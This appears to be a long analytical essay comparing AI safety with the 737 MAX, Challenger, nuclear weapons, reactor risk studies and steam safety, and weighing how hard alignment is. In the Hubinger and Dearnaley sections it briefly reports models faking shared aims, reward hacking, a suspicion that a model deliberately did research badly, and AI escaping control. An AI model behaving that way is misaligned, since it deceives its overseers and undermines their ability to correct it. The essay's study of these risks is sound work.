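The FAA was poorly placed to notice the 737 MAX's flaws because Boeing employees, acting as the agency's representatives, did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while the accident rate fell. Barkett and colleagues argue that this long success led the agency to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

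After the first crash, which killed 189 people, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on certification. Boeing and regulators did correct the fault, as an optimist would expect, but the first crash did not lead them to do so in time to prevent the second.

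AI companies check much of their own work too. Barkett and colleagues note that the companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that letting companies check their own work has a mixed record in many industries, and proposes independent audits with four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

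Small changes can also escape regulation. MCAS grew more dangerous through a series of changes that Boeing had assessed one at a time and found acceptable. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which opens with the 737 MAX, warns that the European Union's AI Act does not make clear how much a company can modify someone else's AI system before taking on legal duties of its own.

### Normalization of deviance

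Greed only partly explains such failures. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters, called O-rings, would fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

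The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, concluded that the managers had sincerely believed the launch was safe. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs because earlier ones didn't lead to disaster. By 1986 NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

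In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues group *Challenger* and the 737 MAX with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had grown used to handling small faults informally and did not understand what was happening inside the reactor. They find four causes across the three cases: pressure to deliver, false confidence from earlier successes, organizations in which warnings do not reach the people who decide, and oversight that has lost its independence.

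The paper argues that AI companies have all four problems. Developers race one another, treat good test scores and a release without incident as proof that a model is safe, and may not pass their safety researchers' concerns on to those who decide on a release. Outsiders struggle to check the models because most of the expertise comes from building them. The paper's main remedy would return the burden of proof to those who want to proceed. A company would need new evidence of safety before each stage of a release, however well the last model had behaved, and the people with the power to stop the release would not answer to those under pressure to ship.

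Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, draw similar lessons from a wider range of disasters. They use *Challenger* to show how organizations misjudge risk and the 737 MAX to show how business pressure overrides safety work. They think many people wrongly treat AI as so novel that its developers must reinvent safety. They also warn against easy fixes such as appointing an official critic, which has little effect if colleagues see the role as a formality.

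The two papers disagree about how different AI is from earlier technologies. Barkett and colleagues concede that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas people often cannot tell whether an AI system's odd behavior is a warning. They think this makes the danger worse. Kroll and colleagues see surprising behavior as common in complicated systems, and they reject talk of existential risk from future AI as a distraction. But they mostly set that risk aside rather than refute it, and their account of how organizations ignore warnings would apply just as well to a company that had built something far more dangerous than today's models.

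### What can three disasters prove?

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how organizations drift into disaster but not how often they do. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 engineering organizations come to accept warning signs and that three of the 600 have a catastrophe. Someone who studied only those three would find the same pattern every time and miss the 597 organizations that had it without a catastrophe. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies, which found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to health care. This makes it more likely that AI companies have the problem too, but it also suggests that the problem usually doesn't end in catastrophe.

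The *Challenger* engineers ran into the same difficulty the night before the launch. The charts they used to argue about temperature concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The danger of cold became much easier to see when the presidential commission later added the flights without O-ring damage. Heat had damaged the O-rings on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder.

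A study of AI companies would likewise need to include organizations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster. Without them, nobody can tell which of the four causes matters most, or how much any of them raises the risk. The three cases do show that experienced engineers, written procedures and a regulator do not guarantee safety, since one clear counterexample can disprove a guarantee, but they cannot show that AI companies are heading for a disaster.

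Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence of normalized deviance at AI companies, such as the departures of safety researchers and changes to safety policies, also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest that researchers collect every published revision of the companies' safety policies and note what came just before each one. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings and make limits on capability clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow rivals' releases and make the language more permissive.

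## Nuclear weapons and reactors

People who fear AI could do far more damage at once than an airliner crash usually compare it to nuclear technology, often mixing two comparisons. In one, AI is like a weapon that states race to build, and the danger is that someone uses it or starts a war to stop a rival from getting it. In the other, AI is like a power plant that must run for decades without a serious accident. Deterrence and treaties deal with the race, while engineering, licensing and inspection deal with accidents.

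Weapons and reactors also have different records. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but power reactors have melted down in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. Someone who says that humanity has managed nuclear technology may be thinking of the weapons, and someone who disagrees may be thinking of the reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many people want to copy for AI, both sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and publishes safety standards for reactors.

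### Forty-three works on AI and nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched scholarly databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but left out those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendation about AI. These criteria suit a review of lessons, but works by writers who think nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI would seldom meet them, so the review can't show how widely researchers accept the comparison.

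The works deal with four problems: how to govern a powerful technology in its first years, how rival states should behave, which international institutions and treaties to create, and how to regulate safety within a country. Only the works on domestic regulation compare AI mainly to nuclear power plants.

Hatz finds that writers often use the nuclear comparison for purposes other than finding a policy to copy. Some borrow vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. Other writers use nuclear history as a warning, for instance about the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules. The comparison can also widen the range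 of ideas people will discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. Hatz answers that these uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is fair, but it limits what the comparison can prove. The word "deterrence" may help someone describe a rivalry over AI without giving any reason to think deterrence would work there. Most of these comparisons support only the conclusion that an idea deserves a closer look, which is the kind of conclusion Thomas Reid drew about life on other planets.

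### How the Baruch Plan failed

The boldest of those ideas dates from 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group proposed that a United Nations authority own all the material that could fuel a bomb and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be helpless if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

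Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a harsher version in June 1946. It would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and subjected violators to "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. The Soviet counterproposal favored the Soviet side. It called for the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

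In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to aim a preventive strike. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years.

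They also warn that the episode is only one case. A single large shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore advise readers to study how people behaved at each stage and to put less weight on how it ended. Anyone who argues that an AI treaty will fail because the Baruch Plan failed is relying on the outcome instead.

Later agreements did better. As Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei suggests that partial measures may be more feasible for AI than a monopoly on the technology, but is unsure which lessons of the Baruch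 Plan matter most.

### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd tried to control the bomb before it existed. In 1933 he realized that if a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, and each of those did the same, the reaction would grow explosively. After 80 doublings it would involve about 10²⁴ atoms, as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money and thought his scheme was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind.

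The discovery of uranium fission made the danger much more real. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilárd asked physicists in early 1939 to stop publishing their most important results, above all how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues. Researchers in Washington and leading British physicists promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused because he disliked secrecy in science, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared that his team would lose credit and funding to rivals who published first. A mistaken press report had also convinced the French team that an American group had already announced the key result.

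Joliot's team published its estimate of the neutron count in April 1939. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done the same.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German bomb project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. According to the report, his campaign largely ended with Joliot's refusal. Weart puts more emphasis on later events. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague asked him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. By the summer of 1940, American physicists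 were censoring their own papers on fission without a government order.

An AI company that won't slow down alone might give reasons similar to Joliot's. But secrecy worked in 1940 partly because France was falling to Germany and few physicists still doubted the danger, and it didn't last. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord points to Soviet spying on the American bomb project and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be so close behind that little time would remain. Ord (2022) also cautions that the bomb's history might have gone differently if repeated, and compares it to "another traveller’s journey in a nearby land".

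### Castle Bravo and the wrong kind of lithium

States also had accidents while racing to build weapons. On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) says the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. By any of these figures, the explosion was more than twice as powerful as predicted.

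About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which turns into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, when neutrons hit it. The tritium then fuses and releases energy. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing, but it also produced tritium in the explosion.

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over about 7,000 square miles. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 Marshall Islanders who were overexposed to radiation. One crew member of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away died of radiation sickness. Public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

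The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had made a similar mistake by leaving out the force that destroyed it. The bomb's designers knew it contained lithium-7 but had one wrong belief about it, which more care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected.

Nielsen thinks Castle Bravo shows that even outstanding scientists can miss dangerous possibilities in nature. He worries that a superintelligence might find such possibilities ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while societies would build defenses no faster than they do now. Its discoveries might include what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. This danger would remain even if alignment succeeded, because an AI system that did what its users wanted could still discover something they could not defend against.

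Castle Bravo supports the first part of that argument better than the rest. It proves that experts can overlook a deadly reaction, but it is little evidence of how many such surprises remain or whether any of them could end civilization. People also remember it because the error was so harmful. Few people cite Koon, another bomb in the same series, which Kunkle and Ristvet list as producing only 0.11 megatons, far less than its designers had hoped. Nielsen also describes a calculation that physicists got right, and he is glad that their mistake was about the lithium instead. In 1946 they investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth, and they concluded that it could not.

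### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

A power plant should never explode, so its designers need to know how often it will fail. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission considered an accident that might kill 3,400 people, in which a reactor's cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts put the odds at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

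Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first serious attempt to calculate how often a reactor's core would melt. His team studied two American plants and traced the chains of failures that could cause a meltdown. For example, if a large pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that chain would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the chains, the team estimated in 1975 that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

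The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies

20,000 × 1/20,000 = 1 core melt

The actual number depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a core melt | Number | Reactor-years for each |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three melted reactors counted separately | 5 | 4,000 |
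| The same five, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 2,500 |

The observed rate is therefore three to eight times the estimate. One earthquake and tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima in 2011, so counting them separately overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Chance could explain part of the gap too. If accidents really happened at random once in 20,000 reactor-years, the probability of seeing three or more by now would be

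1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%

Rasmussen's defenders can also say that he never studied a reactor like Chernobyl's. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. His figure implies an average of 0.25 accidents in that time, and there has been one, at Three Mile Island. If his figure were right, the probability of at least one accident would be about 22%, so the American record is only weak evidence against it. The worldwide record does suggest that his figure was too low for reactors in general.

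Fukushima shows one way such a calculation can go wrong. The plant had several backup generators, but the tsunami flooded nearly all of them at once, so their failures were not independent. In questions and answers published with the study, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, raised the question of how anyone could know that the study had covered every accident. Nobody can be completely sure that a risk analysis has done so, whether it is about reactors or AI.

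The study also understated its uncertainty. According to an NRC history, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The committee also objected to the "soothing tones" of a summary that ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. Rasmussen's team at least had records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable records, so a calculated probability of losing control of a superintelligence would deserve much less trust than his team's estimates.

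A reactor core can also melt without causing a public disaster. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. Likewise, the number of times AI systems slip out of their developers' control would differ from the number of catastrophes, as long as something outside a system can still contain it.

### What Chernobyl changed

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine had no containment building of that kind. Its design also had a dangerous flaw. In most American reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. At Chernobyl, blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb some of them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water.

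On April 26, 1986, operators ran a test at low power, where this effect was strongest, after pulling out nearly all the control rods, which restrain the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to slide back in, but their graphite tips pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly increased the power there. The emergency shutdown thus helped set off the explosion that destroyed the reactor within seconds.

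Engineers then modified the other reactors of this type. They added fixed neutron absorbers, raised the fuel's enrichment from 2% to 2.4% so that the reaction depended less on steam, redesigned the control rods, and cut the time to insert them fully from 18 seconds to 12. Several of these reactors still run in Russia. Designers of new plants put more effort into passive safety, such as tanks from which gravity feeds cooling water to the core when the power fails.

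Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) write in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that disasters such as Chernobyl taught engineers not to rely on external safety devices attached to an unsafe design. They argue that AI developers today make the same mistake by training a model on a huge mass of text and only afterwards adjusting its behavior. They propose building values in from the start by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I" that learns from teachers and family.

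American designers had been building reactors whose chain reaction slows as they heat up since the 1950s, so engineers knew the idea before Chernobyl. The surviving Soviet reactors of Chernobyl's type were modified to correct their unsafe design, and none has exploded since. A design that is inherently safe against one kind of failure can still be vulnerable to another. At Fukushima, the chain reaction did slow when the water boiled, and the reactors shut down properly after the earthquake, but their fuel kept giving off heat, as used fuel always does, and melted without cooling.

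The larger difficulty for Aydin and colleagues is that reactor engineers knew which physical property to change and could calculate the effect, whereas nobody yet knows whether rewriting the training text would make a model's values harder to remove. They offer the idea as something to consider and report no experiment.

### Ten differences from the bomb

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it soon, and they think nuclear technology is much easier to manage. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ten differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence.

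The risks from nuclear weapons differ from those from AI in several ways. A bomb isn't smarter than humanity and doesn't copy itself, improve itself or make its own plans, so a country that builds one controls it. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and making one does not let them deploy 100,000 copies a week later. No venture-backed companies multiply the world's nuclear stockpile by ten every year, and even in the arms race of the 1950s, the number of warheads grew by only about 60% a year. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

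The remaining differences are political. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear weapons kill people, and leaders work hard to avoid a war that could kill them and their families. Yudkowsky and Soares add the one-try argument that the first serious failure to control superintelligence could not be corrected.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI might be an easier problem than nuclear reactors in two respects. First, AI systems could help with alignment, though the two writers doubt this would matter much, because an AI would have to be very capable and already well aligned before anyone could rely on its help. Second, people could have more control over an AI's workings than over a reactor's, which depend on laws of physics that nobody can choose. Developers who knew exactly what they were doing could choose how an AI thinks, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody is anywhere near knowing enough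 to do so.

Their list makes nuclear weapons look a little too manageable. Castle Bravo's yield was about two and a half times what its designers predicted, so the claim that engineers can predict a bomb's power fits mature designs better than new ones. World leaders' caution has not always been enough either, since Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one man's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. The items about self-improvement and planning describe a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so how far they apply depends on what people eventually build.

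### Which differences affect the risk?

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is useful across the whole economy, that private companies build most of it, and that software is much harder to detect than a uranium plant. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts the comparison for the scale of possible harm but points out that a bomb requires rare materials, while AI models spread cheaply once their developers release them.

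These objections are sound, but many of them are more relevant to which institutions would work than to how dangerous AI is. Because AI is useful, a ban would sacrifice its benefits, which is a reason to prefer licenses or limits on the most powerful systems. Private ownership means that a treaty between governments would need domestic laws to support it. Neither fact affects how likely a given AI system is to escape control, so these are reasons to design a different agency from an "IAEA for AI", but not to worry less about the danger.

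By contrast, the differences between AI and nuclear technology in what they can do, and in how well people understand them, directly affect the chance of a catastrophe. An AI system might try to mislead its operators, which a reactor does not do. The extent of the harm also matters, because after Chernobyl there were still engineers who could fix the other reactors, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one able to correct the remaining systems.

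Some differences count on both sides, because they affect how many people can build the dangerous thing. Suppose each developer of a very powerful system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is about 0.3% with three developers and 9.5% with a hundred. These numbers are invented, but they show how cheap copying can raise the risk even if no single system becomes more dangerous. Development that is hard to detect also raises the risk, because a state that can't tell what its rivals are building has more reason to hurry.

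An AI race may also be harder to stop than the nuclear arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to strike back after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A government that believed this would have little reason to stop at matching its rivals.

Part of the detection problem may be solvable. Training the largest models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Among the works Hatz reviews, Baker argues that if inspectors tracked those chips, checking an AI treaty could become no harder than work nuclear inspectors have handled before. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, noting that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that could reveal them. Once somebody has released a trained model, controlling chips does little to stop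 its spread.

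## Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP as measures of how hard alignment is

Making boilers, airplanes and reactors safer took a great deal of work, and some AI researchers use old projects to judge how much work alignment will need. They usually start from a diagram that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted on Twitter in 2023. It marks five possible levels of difficulty for alignment: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American program that landed people on the Moon), P versus NP, and impossible. Curves show how likely different groups think each level is. Roger Dearnaley notes in *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) that the curve for Anthropic peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak around impossible.

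P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, as with sudoku. P versus NP is the mathematical question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

Olah's marks are vivid but imprecise. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin (2023) instead defined each level by the technique that would be enough to align AI. At level 2, training a model on people's ratings of its answers would be enough. At level 6, developers would also have to look inside the model for signs of deception, and at level 9 they would have to abandon the present kind of AI. Martin placed that year's practice between levels 2 and 3. Developers can easily tell which of these techniques they use, but not which one will be enough, and the levels don't show how much more work each requires than the one before.

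Readers still disagree about what "steam engine" means on Olah's diagram. One commenter on Dickens (2026), *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, took it to mean that today's training and testing methods, or others no harder to invent, would keep working all the way to superintelligence. Another took it to mean an amount of effort, so that person-hours could replace the marks on the diagram. Hubinger's use of the scale is closer to the first reading, and Dearnaley's to the second.

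### Hubinger and the easy versions of the problem

In November 2025, Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is trivial or about as hard as the steam engine. One such fault is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Hubinger expected developers to manage to fix these faults. But he thought it was still very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and that little evidence against this had emerged. He was somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could be close.

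His reason was that developers had met mostly the easy versions of the hard problems. People can manage to oversee a system while they can read what it did and see whether it went wrong. Some models had pretended to share their developers' aims, but clumsily, often writing out the plan in reasoning that developers could read. Developers had also done little training on long-term goals in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Such training could reward a model for gathering money and influence.

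If Hubinger is right, we can't tell from the good behavior of the models he was writing about whether alignment is a steam-engine problem or an Apollo problem, because we would see good behavior in either case. We could tell them apart by how well alignment methods work once people can no longer check the results themselves. That point may be closer than it was when he wrote. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers by its AI agents, many of them over 100 pages long. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the papers achieve and how.

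### Counting person-years

Dearnaley tried to quantify the marks in person-years (one person working full time for one year). He had AI models research most of the estimates.

| Project | What he counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, about 1700–1900 | Work on safety only | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, 1903–1972 | All work leading to Apollo, and Apollo itself | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | Research so far | 3,000–6,000 |
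| AI safety, since 2001 | Safety and alignment work so far | 3,600–27,000 |

NASA's own programs from 1958 on, including Apollo, account for about 97% of the rocketry total. For P versus NP, Dearnaley guessed, "very arbitrarily", that a solution would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, which is roughly as much work as steam safety. He concluded that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs a new idea that a government can't get by hiring more people, rather than the amount of work.

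The range for AI safety is so wide because the models disagreed. Their lowest estimate was 3,500 person-years and their highest 26,000. Dearnaley added 100 to 1,200 for research into how language models learn, as he had counted thermodynamics toward steam safety. The middle of the range, on a scale of multiples, is its geometric mean:

√(3,600 × 27,000) ≈ 10,000

He then looked for the year when each older field had done the same amount of work. The shares below are the AI figures divided by his totals, using 3.5 million for rocketry.

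| AI safety work so far | Year steam safety reached it | Share of all steam safety work | Year rocketry reached it | Share of all rocketry work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870 | 12–24% | About 1945 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890 | 33–67% | About 1950 | 0.3% |
| 27,000 | 1895 to after 1900 | 90% or more | About 1954 | 0.8% |

By 1870 engineers had good safety valves, most of thermodynamics and a decade or so of regular boiler inspections. Dearnaley thinks AI safety has not come quite that far, even though 1870 corresponds to the lowest estimate of the work done. In 1954 the United States had a test missile that could fly about 200 miles, and most informed people would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. He thinks AI safety is further along than that. He concludes that alignment is probably more work than steam safety and less than Apollo, unless it needs a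 conceptual breakthrough, which he doubts but can't rule out. He guesses that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the painstaking detail is left out.

### How much rests on one guess

The conclusion depends far more on the estimate that alignment is 10–20% done than on the history. If the field has done 10,000 person-years of work, that estimate puts the whole job at 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is above steam safety and far below Apollo. The job would be as small as steam safety only if the field were at least a third done, and as big as Apollo only if it were no more than 0.3% done. Any guess between 0.3% and 33% leads to Dearnaley's conclusion, so the conclusion is fairly robust, but it adds little to the guess.

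The comparison with steam is less robust. On the lowest count, alignment has had 3,600 person-years of work so far. If that is 10–20% of the work needed, the total is 18,000 to 36,000 person-years, about as much as steam safety took.

He calls his guess a gut feeling, but he gives reasons for it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so nobody has to write those values out by hand, as researchers once feared. The field also has theories that make useful predictions and standard methods for testing models. But the history of rocketry is a reason to be cautious about such judgments. By his own figures, less than 1% of the work in rocketry had been done by 1954, and the Moon landing came only 15 years later because the US government decided to pay for it. He also places AI safety ahead of rocketry in 1954 partly because investors are betting heavily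 on people building and controlling very capable AI, but their confidence is evidence of how much money is available rather than how well anyone understands the problem.

The historical totals are uncertain too. The largest part of the steam figure is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, which the AI model based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, but multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500. The lower figure could be right if there were few inspectors in the early years. If the higher figure is right, steam safety took about twice as much work as Dearnaley thinks, and alignment looks less hard by comparison. His count also stops around 1900, when he considers steam engines reasonably safe, before the Brockton explosion and the American boiler code.

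The AI models' estimates for AI safety differed so much that Dearnaley wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the job badly. ChatGPT's highest estimate, made with its own research, was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. He found no clear reason for the gap.

A bigger problem is that he counted different things in different fields. For steam he counted only people whose main work was safety, but for rocketry he counted everyone, because a rocket has to be fairly safe to reach its destination at all. He also says that counting only safety work for steam is useful because it spaces the marks more evenly on a logarithmic scale. Even spacing makes the diagram neater, but it isn't evidence that Apollo was a hundred times harder. If a tenth of the work on rockets was safety work, the comparable figure for Apollo would be 350,000 person-years.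 If it was a hundredth, the figure would be 35,000, hardly more than steam. These fractions are invented, but nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

A person-year of work also achieves more in 2026 than it did in 1850. An engineer then might wait weeks for a letter about someone else's burst boiler, while an alignment researcher can run an experiment on a small model in an afternoon and read about other experiments the same day. Adjusting for this makes alignment look harder relative to steam. If a modern person-year equals five from 1850, alignment researchers have already done the equivalent of 50,000 1850 person-years, more than all the work on steam safety, and almost nobody thinks alignment is finished.

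### One missing idea or many layers

This arithmetic doesn't apply if alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Dearnaley says people who hold this view usually believe that much current safety work will be useless against superintelligence, and that success needs some abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. If they are right, the share of the work completed could be close to zero no matter how many person-years have gone into it.

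He finds this implausible because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing faults one after another. Windows on Theory likewise predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and calls for many imperfect defenses, each catching some of what the others miss. Boilers and aircraft support this view up to a point, but layers of precautions work when people know what each layer has to stop. Dearnaley concedes that nobody could have made steam engines safe without understanding most of thermodynamics, or aircraft safe without understanding how air flows.

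If alignment is missing an idea, it is most likely one about how to control systems much smarter than their makers. Dearnaley doubts that the methods must be too clever for the system to understand. He knows that evolution uses hormones such as oxytocin to make him love his wife and child, and how it does so. He thinks he might have been able to free himself from their influence, but he has never wanted to. If a mind can understand where its motives come from and still keep them, greater intelligence won't necessarily make it lose them.

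The same example also supports the opposite view. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but Dearnaley admits that he has never become a sperm donor, which would serve that end much better. The simple mechanism made him care about his family but not about what evolution was selecting for. If an AI turned out like that, it would firmly hold goals slightly different from the ones its developers intended. He accepts that developers would have to do better than evolution did, and that his own experience is far from a test.

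### When AI does the work

Person-years of human effort were a natural measure of difficulty when people did all the work, but in mathematics they no longer do. Metz, in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, describes how about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours in September 2026. If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. OpenAI's researchers helped by passing ideas between groups of agents.

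The October papers needed much less. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved at least 372, using on average about as much computing power as a public model uses in three hours of reasoning. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these included 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics. The three-hour average excludes the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems, which OpenAI has not identified, so nobody outside the company can check whether the problems that took people the most effort were also the hardest for the AI. But experts had spent decades on many of the solved problems, and that was clearly a poor guide to how long an AI would need.

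P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), although AI had by then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. A close relative of P versus NP, which concerns the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers, had also been solved. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have shortcuts for calculating the determinant of a large table, but nobody had found one for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Anthropic's model proved that no such shortcut exists, at least for methods that only add and multiply.

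OpenAI published its own proof on the same day, November 23. Neither proof settles P versus NP, but Dearnaley had named studying the permanent and the determinant as one of two promising ways to attack it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

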